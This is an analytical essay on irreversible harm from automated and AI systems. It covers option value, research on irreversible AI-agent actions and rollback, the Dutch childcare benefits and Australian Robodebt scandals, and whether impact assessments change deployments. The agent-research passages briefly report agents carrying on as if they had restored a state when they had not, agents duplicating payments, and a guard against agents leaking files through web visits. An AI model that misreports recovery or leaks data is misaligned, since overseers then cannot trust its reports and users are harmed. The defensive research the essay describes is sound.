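A permanent harm is usually worse than a temporary one because it lasts longer, and an analyst can account for that with a higher severity rating. Irreversibility is also a separate reason for caution, whatever the size of the harm, because an organisation that can't undo a decision can't act on what it learns afterwards.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will later value it. The owner can postpone development but can't undo it. Arrow and Fisher showed that this loss of flexibility counts against development even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value."

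In an invented example, deploying an AI system brings a gain of 10 in the first year. After that, it has a 70% chance of bringing another 20 and a 30% chance of causing a loss of 60. The organisation will know which by the end of the first year.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now and withdraw if the news is bad | 10 + 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 | 24 |
| Deploy now with no way to withdraw | 10 + 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 60 | 6 |
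| Wait a year, then deploy only if the news is good | 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 | 14 |

The organisation should deploy now if it can withdraw the system, because deploying is then worth 24 and waiting is worth 14. Otherwise it should wait, because deploying is worth only 6. An ordinary cost-benefit test would have approved the irreversible deployment because 6 is more than zero. The possible loss is 60 in both cases, and being able to escape it is worth 18, the difference between 24 and 6. A few extra points on a form like Canada's can't represent that value, because it depends on what the organisation might learn and when.

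Real systems are usually only partly reversible. If withdrawing the system costs an amount c, deploying is worth 24 − 0.3c, which is better than waiting as long as c is below about 33. The organisation therefore needs to estimate the cost of withdrawal, including costs to other people, because if it counts only its engineers' time, it will nearly always conclude that it should deploy.

Waiting makes sense only if the organisation can learn without deploying the system fully. If it can't, it will know no more in a year than it does today, and deploying then would have an expected value of −4 (14 − 18). It would therefore never deploy and would end up with nothing, which is worse than 6. If it can learn from a trial, the trial must cost less than 8 and be reasonably accurate. For example, a trial that never gives a false alarm must still catch more than about 56% of bad cases for waiting to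 beat an irreversible deployment.

The benefits agency could run the model for a year without acting on its flags. Investigators would check the flagged claims while payments continued, and the agency would find out that one flag in five was wrong. It would not find out how many families lose their homes when their payments stop, because nobody would have missed a payment. For that, it could find out what happened to the 400 households a year whose payments caseworkers used to stop by mistake.

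Waiting can also do permanent harm. If the agency had a model that found people who were owed benefits but hadn't claimed them, delaying its use by a year would leave some children hungry for that year, and no later payment would change that. The option-value argument supports whichever choice keeps more options open, which is often but not always the slower one. It also adds up gains and losses across people, so someone who holds the human-rights view would not accept a net gain as a reason to risk a family's home.

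### How often AI agents do something irreversible

AI agents make this more pressing because they act without waiting for a person to carry out a recommendation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest count so far of how often their actions are irreversible. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single action such as running a program or sending a message, from agents its customers had built. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, for example sending an email to a customer.

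That rate is low, but there are good reasons not to rely on it. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified each call separately and couldn't always tell real actions from tests. For privacy reasons, nobody could check the underlying data by hand. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where programmers routinely keep old versions of their work. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have since taken on much longer jobs.

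If each call independently has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 calls has about a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). The real figure is probably lower, because irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain kinds of task, but it would still be far above 0.8%.

Counting single calls also misses harm that builds up from steps that are each reversible. Suppose the benefits agency uses an agent that suspends a payment on Monday, notifies the housing office on Tuesday and closes the file in week six because the claimant hasn't answered a letter. An official could have undone any of these steps on the day it happened, but by week eight the landlord has let the flat to someone else.

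Reversible steps can produce an irreversible result when a deadline passes, other people act on what they have been told, or somebody overwrites the record of the earlier state. Steps that are harmless separately can also cause irreversible harm when combined. Reading a private file changes nothing, and visiting a web page usually changes nothing, but an agent that does both can leak the file.

Software can watch for this last combination. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a guard that treats any outgoing call as irreversible once the agent has read some data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs and looked at 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. The guard would have paused all 29, while a simpler rule that paused only for actions that change something would have paused 18. Across 1,209 harmless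 runs, the guard triggered 1,904 approval requests, only nine more than the simpler rule. The whole advantage came from treating web visits as possible leaks, and nobody has shown that it would hold for other kinds of attack.

### What recent tests of undo show

In June 2026, *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, reported that researchers built rollback mechanisms but almost never measured how well they worked. Several groups have since measured this.

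Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent restoring it can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A stopped payment at the benefits agency meets the first two conditions, since the agency knows what it owed and can send it. It fails the third as soon as the recipient's rent is late. An eviction also fails the second, because the agency cannot put a family back into a flat that has a new tenant.

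They grade actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. The grade depends on the rater's judgement. When Sufi rated 148 tools with help from an AI model, he agreed with the project's own draft register on 75 of them and gave a more pessimistic rating to 67. Part of the difference came from assumptions about whether outsiders would see the result. An official at the benefits agency, with less training, faces the same problem when choosing between "likely reversible" and "difficult to reverse".

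Their file tests confirm the danger of the Friday rollback. An agent changed a file, someone else edited it, and the researchers then restored the copy saved before the agent's change. This erased the other person's work every time. A method that compared the versions and removed only the agent's change worked when the edits were in different paragraphs. When both were on the same line, it left the decision to a person.

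Restoring a saved copy works much better than trying to reconstruct the earlier state. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) tested two ways of undoing a change to the instructions of an AI agent serving an airline's customers. Restoring the saved instructions returned the agent to its old behaviour, as far as the researchers could tell given random variation. When a model had to write the undo without seeing the old instructions, its three attempts produced agents that matched the original on 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks. Two runs of the unchanged agent matched each other on 98%.

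More important for impact analysis, a change altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation before it was undone. Across three changes, 20 tasks went from success to failure and 18 went from failure to success, so the average success rate hardly moved. At the benefits agency, a new version of the model could keep the share of wrong flags at 20% and still wrongly flag hundreds of households that the old version would not have flagged. Restoring the old version would not reverse the harm already done to those households.

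Agents are also much worse at recovering from a fault than at completing a task without one. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated a common fault in which a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost. Agents completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong, but recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of the tasks they could do. Agents that simply retried repeated the action in 53% of trials, for example by charging a customer twice. Those tests used two small open models, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 did worse, recovering about a fifth of the time when they simply retried.

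Changing the receiving system helped. If every request carries a unique label and the receiver ignores requests whose label it has already seen, retrying is harmless. When all the simulated services worked this way, the two commercial models recovered in 97% of cases and made no duplicate payments. The benefits agency should insist on this for back pay. If an agent repairing the first cascade pays a household twice, it creates a debt, and reclaiming that debt automatically starts a second cascade.

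The timing of the fault also mattered. On four multi-part tasks, the commercial models that simply retried recovered 77% of the time if the fault came before anything had changed, 43% if it came after the change was complete, and never if it came halfway through. So a drill that interrupts the process only at the start will overstate how often the system recovers.

Agents seldom return to an earlier state without being told to. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) put agents that use a mouse and keyboard into a faulty state. The best open model returned to the earlier state less than 1% of the time. Explicit instructions to do so raised success by about 18 percentage points on average across the models, but recovery was still far from complete. Some weaker models finished fewer tasks when they tried to recover, because they carried on as if they had restored the earlier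 state when they had not.

Bang and colleagues judged success in a way worth copying. Because a screen can look right while a hidden setting is wrong, they also repeated the rest of the original task from the restored state and checked whether it still worked. The equivalent test for a household is whether it can do what it could do before. A family may get its money back and an apology but still be turned down by every landlord because a tenant-screening company has the eviction on file.

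Rewinding can help an agent a great deal within its own workspace. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) let agents return to an earlier checkpoint with notes on what had gone wrong, and success on long engineering tasks rose from 62.2% to 87.8%. But the system restores only files in one directory, so it can't take back a message or a request to an outside service. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also notes that software can always cut an agent's memory back to an earlier point but can only partly restore the world outside.

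Users also need to see which effects can be undone and which can't. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), the undo window shows which steps it would restore and marks the ones it can't, to prevent an "illusion of complete reversibility". An investigator who cancels a flag could see a similar notice that the payment will restart on Thursday but the housing office has already refused the family a flat.

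### What the Dutch government could not give back

Two governments have had to try to undo harm on a very large scale after wrongly pursuing people over benefits. In the Netherlands, from the mid-2000s to 2019, the tax authority accused tens of thousands of parents of misusing childcare benefits. It stopped their payments and reclaimed what it had already paid, often tens of thousands of euros per family. It could demand a whole year's benefit back over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. A parliamentary committee described the affair in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), and the government resigned in January 2021.

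The harm spread as parents fell into debt, lost jobs and homes, and divorced. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 1,100 children from affected families whom the authorities had placed in care between 2015 and 2020. It later compared these families with similar ones and found no sign that the benefits affair had made child-protection measures more likely. This is a reason not to attribute every later misfortune to the first mistake, though an average over thousands of families can't show what happened in any one of them.

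The government set aside about €500 million in 2020 to repair the harm. Within two years the estimate had passed €5 billion, and it kept rising. Nearly 70,000 parents applied, and the government recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims. Each recognised family was due at least €30,000. Even €5 billion comes to about €125,000 per recognised family, including administration and the debts that the state cancelled or paid off. The repairs were still under way in 2025.

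It took so long partly because officials had to reconstruct each family's history from incomplete files, some more than ten years old. The flat payment was a sensible way to get money to people sooner, but many families had lost more than it covered and had to wait for an individual assessment. No payment could undo the years that parents had spent in poverty or that their children had spent growing up in it.

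Automation played a smaller part than people often suppose. From 2013 the tax authority used a model that scored applications for risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for checking. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor and gave officials no reasons for a score. That made the selection discriminatory, but officials stopped the payments, and the demand for full repayment came from a harsh reading of the law that the highest administrative court accepted until 2019. In one of the best-known cases, a fraud team pursued some 300 families because of the childminding agency they used, without using a model to choose them.

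If the tax authority had switched off the model in 2015, it would have chosen fewer foreign parents for checks, but it would have ruined the parents it did choose just as badly. An impact analysis limited to the software would have covered how parents were selected but not the repayment rule, which caused most of the harm.

### What Australia's refunds left out

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on automation far more heavily, although the calculation was simple enough to do by hand. From 2015 the government compared people's benefits with their yearly income from tax records, spreading that income evenly over 26 fortnights. A woman who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she truthfully reported no income. The government would then demand money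 back, and she would have to find old payslips to prove that she didn't owe it.

Staff had previously checked such mismatches before claiming a debt. Without that step, the government could send around 20,000 letters a week, about as many as it used to send in a year. The automation both caused the errors and increased their number.

When a Federal Court judge approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million.

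The three kinds of reversal happened years apart. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averages alone, which it could do by instructing staff. In 2020 it began to cancel the debts and refund the money. Its own computers held the names and amounts, so it could do this for nearly everyone at once, which the Dutch could not. The refunds averaged about A$1,970 per person who had paid.

Restoration has gone much less well. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million to compensate people for years without their money, which was less than A$300 for each person who had paid. A royal commission later uncovered more about what officials knew, and in September 2025, nearly six years after the averaging stopped, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

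The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also heard from two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts. Cancelling the debt and refunding the estate does not reverse a death. Other people had sold belongings, abandoned courses or avoided claiming benefits they were entitled to because they feared another letter, and no register lists these people.

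The Australian government made refunds quickly because it had a complete record of its own actions, whereas the Dutch repairs were slow because the damage had spread to marriages, credit files and schools, where the government had no records. An organisation that wants to be able to repair its mistakes should therefore keep records of its own actions permanently and collect some records of the wider damage while it still can.

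### A completed record for the benefits agency

An impact analysis can document reversibility with one short record for each harm. The example below uses invented figures. It covers a version of the plan in which the agency also offers landlords a rent guarantee, paying any flagged tenant's arrears until an investigator has decided the case.

| Entry | Stopped payment | Missed rent | Eviction |
|---|---|---|---|
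| Harm | 1,000 honest households a year go without €2,000 each over eight weeks | 300 of them fall behind on rent, by €1,200 on average | 26 lose their homes, instead of 50 without the guarantee |
| Reversal method | Cancel the flag and send back pay with interest | Pay the landlord, who withdraws any notice | Find a comparable flat, pay for the move and correct the tenancy record |
| Time limit | One week, when many households run out of money | Four weeks, when local landlords start sending notices | Eight weeks, when landlords find new tenants; after that only a different flat is possible |
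| Cost | €2 million, which the agency owed anyway, plus interest | €1.8 million in advance, partly recovered | €30,000 each, or €780,000 a year |
| Who pays | The benefits budget | The fraud unit | The fraud unit; the city's housing office provides the flat |
| Evidence that reversal was tested | In a drill with 40 test payments, 38 arrived within three days and two went to closed accounts | In a trial, 24 of 30 landlords accepted the guarantee | Of ten families evicted after caseworkers' mistakes, seven had a comparable flat within a year |
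| Residual harm | Hunger, borrowing, the distress of an accusation | Damaged relations with the landlord | A lost school term; about eight families a year still without a comparable flat after twelve months |
| Trigger for stopping | Back pay takes more than five days on average in any week | A landlord sends notice to a tenant whose flag is still unchecked | One eviction after a wrong flag |

The time limits are the most informative entries. The agency can reliably reverse a stopped payment, but its investigators take eight weeks to reach a case, and many households run out of money within one week. If the form asked only whether the harm is reversible, the agency could truthfully answer yes without recording this delay.

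The agency can't tell in advance which flags are wrong, so the guarantee has to cover all 5,000 flagged households. If 30% of them fall behind by €1,200 each, the agency has to advance €1.8 million. It can recover €360,000 from the back pay of the 300 honest households among them, but may never recover some of the rest. That is still much less than the €8 million it would cost to keep paying every fraudulent claim for eight weeks, though the guarantee protects only tenants and only their homes.

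The figure of 26 evictions comes from applying the trial result. The guarantee would save 24 of the 30 households whose arrears began with the suspension. It would do little for the 20 that were already behind, because their landlords had grounds to evict them anyway. A reader of the record can challenge each of these steps, and can also see that the evidence on rehousing is thin, because seven families out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%.

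The entry on who pays affects behaviour as well as accounting. If the fraud unit keeps the savings from the model while the city pays for the hostels, the unit has no financial reason to shorten its investigations. Charging the unit for each eviction gives it a financial reason to do so.

A trigger should respond to something that happens while the harm is still reversible. The trigger in the second column does this, because an eviction notice leaves time to pay the landlord. The trigger in the last column comes too late to help the family concerned and can protect only families affected later.

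That last trigger also conflicts with the forecast. The agency promises to stop after the first eviction but expects 26 a year, or one every two weeks, so it would have to switch the system off almost as soon as it began causing evictions. It could raise the trigger to 30 a year, but it would then have to state in writing that it is prepared to evict 26 honest families a year to catch fraud. Otherwise it has to change the plan before launch, most obviously by having an investigator read a tenant's file before the payment stops.

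## Whether impact analyses change what gets deployed

In its record, the benefits agency forecast 26 evictions a year and promised to stop after one. Supporters of the human-rights, scoring and systemic-risk views expect an organisation that writes this down to notice the problem and change its plan. Supporters of the after-the-fact view expect the agency to file the document and launch the model it has already bought.

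Published assessments are poor evidence of whether impact analyses change what gets deployed. Canadian departments publish only the final version of their questionnaire, so readers can't see what changed after the first. If a department drops a project after the first version, it never publishes an assessment of that project. The published record therefore leaves out the projects that assessments affected most. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare plans before and after the analysis, including abandoned plans.

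### What organisations assess without a legal duty

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) has at least established what organisations were doing before Article 27 applied. For its report *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers held 38 interviews about AI systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. Of these, 26 were with people at providers, deployers or organisations that were both, and 12 were with experts.

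None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. Most of them overlooked the right closest to their own work:

| Field | Interviews | What providers and deployers said about the field's central right |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum | 10 | Two people at providers saw no risk to the right to asylum |
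| Education | 6 | Nobody mentioned the right to education |
| Employment | 7 | Nobody mentioned the right to work and to choose an occupation |
| Law enforcement | 6 | Nobody mentioned the presumption of innocence |
| Public benefits | 9 | Nobody mentioned the right to social security, though one provider mentioned loss of income |

FRA gives no example of a provider or deployer that had assessed whether a harm could be reversed or what further harms it might cause. Its main research questions didn't cover either subject, so the lack of examples is weaker evidence than the missing rights. An expert on asylum came closest to describing a cascade, explaining that if software fails to recognise an applicant's dialect, officials may presume that the applicant is lying, which weakens the whole claim.

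Some deployers couldn't have traced cascade effects even with a good impact analysis form. One deployer told FRA that it used a system to search asylum hearings for security-related information and passed the results to the security authorities, who never reported back.

FRA didn't count how many systems were changed, delayed or dropped, and its examples are mixed. A deployer in recruitment measured bias by gender and age, and its staff became more aware of the problem, but no new measures followed. A deployer in education realised that its software might underrate children who speak another language at home. It asked the provider to adjust the reading texts and to let schools register these children as second-language learners. Supporters of impact analysis hope for this kind of change, but FRA doesn't attribute it to a formal assessment.

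A reassuring assessment can also keep a system from being changed. The deployer of a tool that scores prisoners for risk cited two audits that had found no bias, but an expert told FRA that the tool appeared to give Roma prisoners systematically higher scores. The audits and the expert could not both be right, yet the audits made further checks seem unnecessary.

The sample was small and not random, and some interviewees described the same system, so "none of the 26" can't be used to estimate a rate for Europe. The interviews also took place before the duty applied, so they can't show whether it will work. They do show that awareness of AI's risks had not produced structured assessments by itself, which is an argument for a legal duty. One provider said its customers hadn't shown enough interest in fundamental rights for it to develop internal guidelines. A duty on those customers might change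 that.

Another expert believed that officials in the Dutch childcare benefits affair would probably have concluded "we're not going to do this" if they had considered fundamental rights. That is plausible for the discriminatory risk model, but less plausible for the repayment rule, which caused most of the harm.

### Completed assessments in Canada and the Netherlands

Canada has published more about its government's AI systems than most countries, but the studies of that material don't measure effects on decisions. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examines one completed Canadian impact assessment, for a tool that reads employee reviews, and finds little explanation of why the system might cause harm. Many of the answers were yes or no, with no room to elaborate. A single form is limited evidence, and the government has since expanded the questionnaire. The criticism still matters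 because engineers need to know more than that "the stakes are high" to decide what to fix.

In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) studied all 409 systems in the federal AI register that Canada released in November 2025. The register, which is separate from the impact assessments, describes systems that 42 departments and agencies are developing or already using. They found that 86% of the systems served internal efficiency. The entries described the systems' technical capabilities but seldom the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that staff need to operate the systems. Das and colleagues warn that such a register can offer "visibility without contestability".

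That would be a problem at the benefits agency. An entry reading "identifies claims for review" would be accurate, but a claimant who read it would not learn that her payment stops before the review begins. However, Das and colleagues analysed the register's wording and did not observe the departments at work, so their study can't show whether having to describe a system led any department to change it.

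The Dutch government has tested a full rights assessment, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), on real cases. The assessment is a set of questions that lawyers, technical staff and managers discuss together. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 pilots, whose participants included eight municipal projects, the tax administration and the military police. The standard programme took five hours, usually spread over two or three days.

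Participants liked the assessment, including those who had been sceptical. They valued hearing how colleagues in other roles had made decisions, and one said it had "brought things to light" that needed action beyond the project. In some pilots, the discussion raised ethical problems serious enough that the team had to review the case with the people responsible for it.

However, almost all the organisations brought an algorithm they had already developed or were using. They could check whether their safeguards were adequate, but most could no longer easily decide to build something else. Some hadn't decided beforehand who would receive the finished document or whether it would inform any decision.

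Straatman and colleagues don't report how many systems the organisations changed, delayed or dropped. The pilots were meant to promote the method and collect feedback. Utrecht University, which had developed the method and supervised about half of the pilots, generally had no access to the completed documents. The organisations had all volunteered, and the researchers acknowledge that volunteers were less likely to submit a very risky or controversial algorithm.

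Amsterdam dropped a system much like the benefits agency's. The city built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. It tested the model for bias, took outside advice and consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, which opposed the plan. The city still ran a trial on real applications in 2023. According to a 2025 joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the trial revealed new biases and no clear improvement on caseworkers' work, and the city abandoned the model.

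The trial results stopped Smart Check after written objections had failed to. This partly supports the sceptics. But the city checked the model for bias during the trial because its earlier work had identified bias as a danger, and it ran the trial because it wasn't sure the model was fair. It isn't possible to tell from one case how much of the outcome was due to the analysis and how much to the trial evidence.

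### What happened to New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required something narrower since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year, and must publish the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by race and sex:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most often selected group

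*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law requires no action when an audit finds a disparity. If a tool selects 50% of men and 25% of women, a ratio of 0.5 for women, the employer may keep using it unchanged. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and in its first six months researchers found only 19 published audits.

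For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. An outsider can't tell how many of the other 373 broke the law, since some may not have used such a tool and others may have decided theirs was outside the definition. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) cites employers' discretion to decide whether their tools are covered as the reason the law has had limited effect.

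In December 2025 New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city department responsible for enforcement had found one.

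Even a published audit can hide disparities if it merges data from different jobs. Suppose an employer uses one tool to fill two jobs, and 100 men and 100 women apply for each. The tool selects 50 men and 25 women for the warehouse job, and 25 men and 50 women for the office job. The impact ratio for the disadvantaged group is 0.5 in each job, but the combined figures are 75 of 200 men and 75 of 200 women, a ratio of 1. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, the city's own worked example appears to merge data this way, sometimes across several employers.

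Galdon Clavell and González Sendino collected audits for their auditing firm that had been made under the law. The problems they list in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) include unreliable data and gaps in the groups covered.

None of this research measured whether employers changed or withdrew a hiring tool. New York's experience is good evidence that a duty to publish achieves little when employers decide whether it applies to them and the enforcer rarely disagrees. It is weaker evidence about impact analysis in general, because the law requires a test of selection rates, not a study of what happens to the people a tool rejects.

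### Who decides what counts as an impact

The accountability critics' deeper objection, beyond weak enforcement, is that an organisation that defines its own impacts will define them to suit itself, even if it completes every form on time.

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), law professor Andrew Selbst distinguishes between two aims of impact assessments: making an organisation consider harms early, while it can still change the design, and creating a record from which regulators and the public can learn. He argues that a law on a new technology has to leave much to the organisation's judgement. A company under pressure to sell its product and avoid lawsuits will tend to interpret its duties in the way that disturbs its business least. If most companies do the same, regulators and courts may come to accept the common practice as what the law requires.

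Metcalf and colleagues (2021) distinguish harms from impacts in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*. A harm happens to a person, while an impact is what an assessor chooses to describe or measure in place of the harm. Whoever makes that choice largely determines what the organisation is accountable for.

An official at the benefits agency could fill in the whole impact analysis honestly and still easily choose the wrong measure. The agency's database records when each payment stopped and restarted, so the average delay in days is easy to report. Evictions are recorded in court files and hostel registers that the agency never sees. If the official reports an average delay of 56 days, the agency could set a target of 50 and meet it, and the number of families who lose their homes may hardly change.

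FRA's interviews suggest that such definitions arise naturally. One interviewee said a system was not high-risk because it processed no personal data, and another said this was because existing safeguards had already ruled out any risk. Neither reason comes from the AI Act's definition. Some people who worked with the same system disagreed about whether it was high-risk.

Defenders of impact analysis can reply that a convenient document is still more useful than none. If the agency writes that suspensions cause "short delays", a tenants' adviser with ten eviction notices can prove it wrong. Selbst himself thought the record might remain valuable even if the analysis failed to change a company's thinking. But the adviser can challenge the document only if she can read it, so the critics' remedies begin with publication.

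### Publication, outside review and participation

Companies object that publication would expose trade secrets, and public bodies add that it would help people cheat. Both concerns are reasonable for the inner workings of a fraud model, but not for the consequences of its mistakes. Knowing that 1,000 honest households lose their payments each year, and that some lose their homes, would do little to help someone cheat. Error rates are a harder case, because a provider may not want competitors to know that a fifth of its flags are wrong. A public agency can deal with that by making publication a condition of the contract.

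The AI Act requires partial disclosure. FRA explains that a summary of the rights assessment will go into a public EU database, except for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. The people affected in those fields have the least power to ask for it. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request the underlying documents when they need them for their work.

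Publication also depends on organisations reporting which AI systems they have. A state audit of New York City's use of AI raised concerns about the city's reliance on its agencies to report their tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A spokesperson replied that the city's annual report in March had documented a record number of tools. That is encouraging, but the count doesn't show which tools agencies left out.

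Probably the best argument against full publication is that staff will write less candidly, and so less usefully, if they expect a journalist or an opposing lawyer to read every sentence. The Dutch pilots give this some support, because participants valued the open discussion more than the paperwork. An agency could keep the notes of that discussion private and publish the forecast, the safeguards and the changes it made. Candour is a poor reason to withhold the number of evictions, because the agency would get that number by following up the households, not from frank discussion among staff.

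Outside review addresses convenient definitions more directly, because a reviewer with enough access can question the choice of "days of delay" before the agency adopts it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules largely let the auditor decide how to examine the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision. A reviewer who tested only the benefits agency's model would learn that one flag in five is wrong, but not that payments stop before an investigator reads the file.

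Review can be inexpensive. Straatman and colleagues recommend four to eight participants, so a five-hour assessment takes 20 to 40 hours of staff time, or €1,200 to €2,400 at €60 an hour, before any preparation or follow-up. Another 40 hours from an outside reviewer would add €2,400, which is about 2 cents per claim at the benefits agency and €12 per decision at a firm that makes 200 decisions a year. This cost is a good reason to exempt some small firms from outside review, but not an agency that can stop the income of thousands of families.

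A shortage of reviewers may be a greater obstacle than the cost of the analyses. FRA concludes that self-assessment works only alongside independent bodies with enough staff and expertise in fundamental rights, and it reports that some data protection authorities struggle to find resources for their existing duties.

The people affected by a system would contribute knowledge that neither the agency nor a reviewer has. Russo Botero and Scott (2025), in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, argue for their participation on behalf of IA Ciudadana, a Spanish coalition of 17 organisations. However, several organisations in the Dutch pilots questioned what a citizens' panel would add.

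Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients shows the value and limits of consultation. Its members opposed the model before the trial, but the city proceeded anyway. Agencies could be required to answer each of a council's objections in writing before launch, without giving the council a veto, which would let a few unelected people overrule a public body. If a tenants' adviser predicted evictions and the agency replied that it expected none, the public could compare both predictions with the outcome a year later.

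### Better forms and a better test

Researchers have also tried to improve the documents. Bogucka and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, developed a template with 14 practitioners and 6 compliance experts. They used it to write a report on an AI meeting assistant, which they showed to 8 practitioners and 5 experts, who found that it contained the information they needed. Participants thought it could also guide the design of a system. The study did not follow a project to see whether its developers built anything differently.

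Later researchers have mostly studied whether people list more harms when they use a tool, as Govers and colleagues did in their 2026 workshops, or what users want from a form. Dutch participants wanted a short screening test and a shorter questionnaire, and they wanted the form merged with the data protection assessment. Some of FRA's interviewees asked for checklists, and one suggested an AI service that would interview staff and assess their answers. One expert's company already uses a simplified questionnaire that covers 50 rights and sets aside the irrelevant ones at the start.

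Shorter forms would help busy officials, and more organisations would probably complete them, but they would also be easier to fill in without thinking. Straatman and colleagues warn that an assessment can become a "checkbox" exercise, in which people write whatever seems to be required. Adding a dated entry for what the organisation changed because of the analysis would make this easier to detect. An agency could still invent a change, but a regulator with 200 forms would notice if 190 of them recorded none.

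A regulator could directly measure how impact assessments affect deployment plans by randomly choosing which of its agencies start the assessments this year and which start next year. Both groups would submit their plans at the beginning and again at launch. The second group would show how often agencies change their plans without an assessment. If 10% of agencies made a substantial change without an assessment and 25% did so with one, about 100 agencies in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

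The regulator would have to include abandoned projects and have someone judge the changes without knowing which group an agency was in. It should also track what happens to the affected people after launch, because an agency can rewrite a plan thoroughly and still cut off rent money to the same families.
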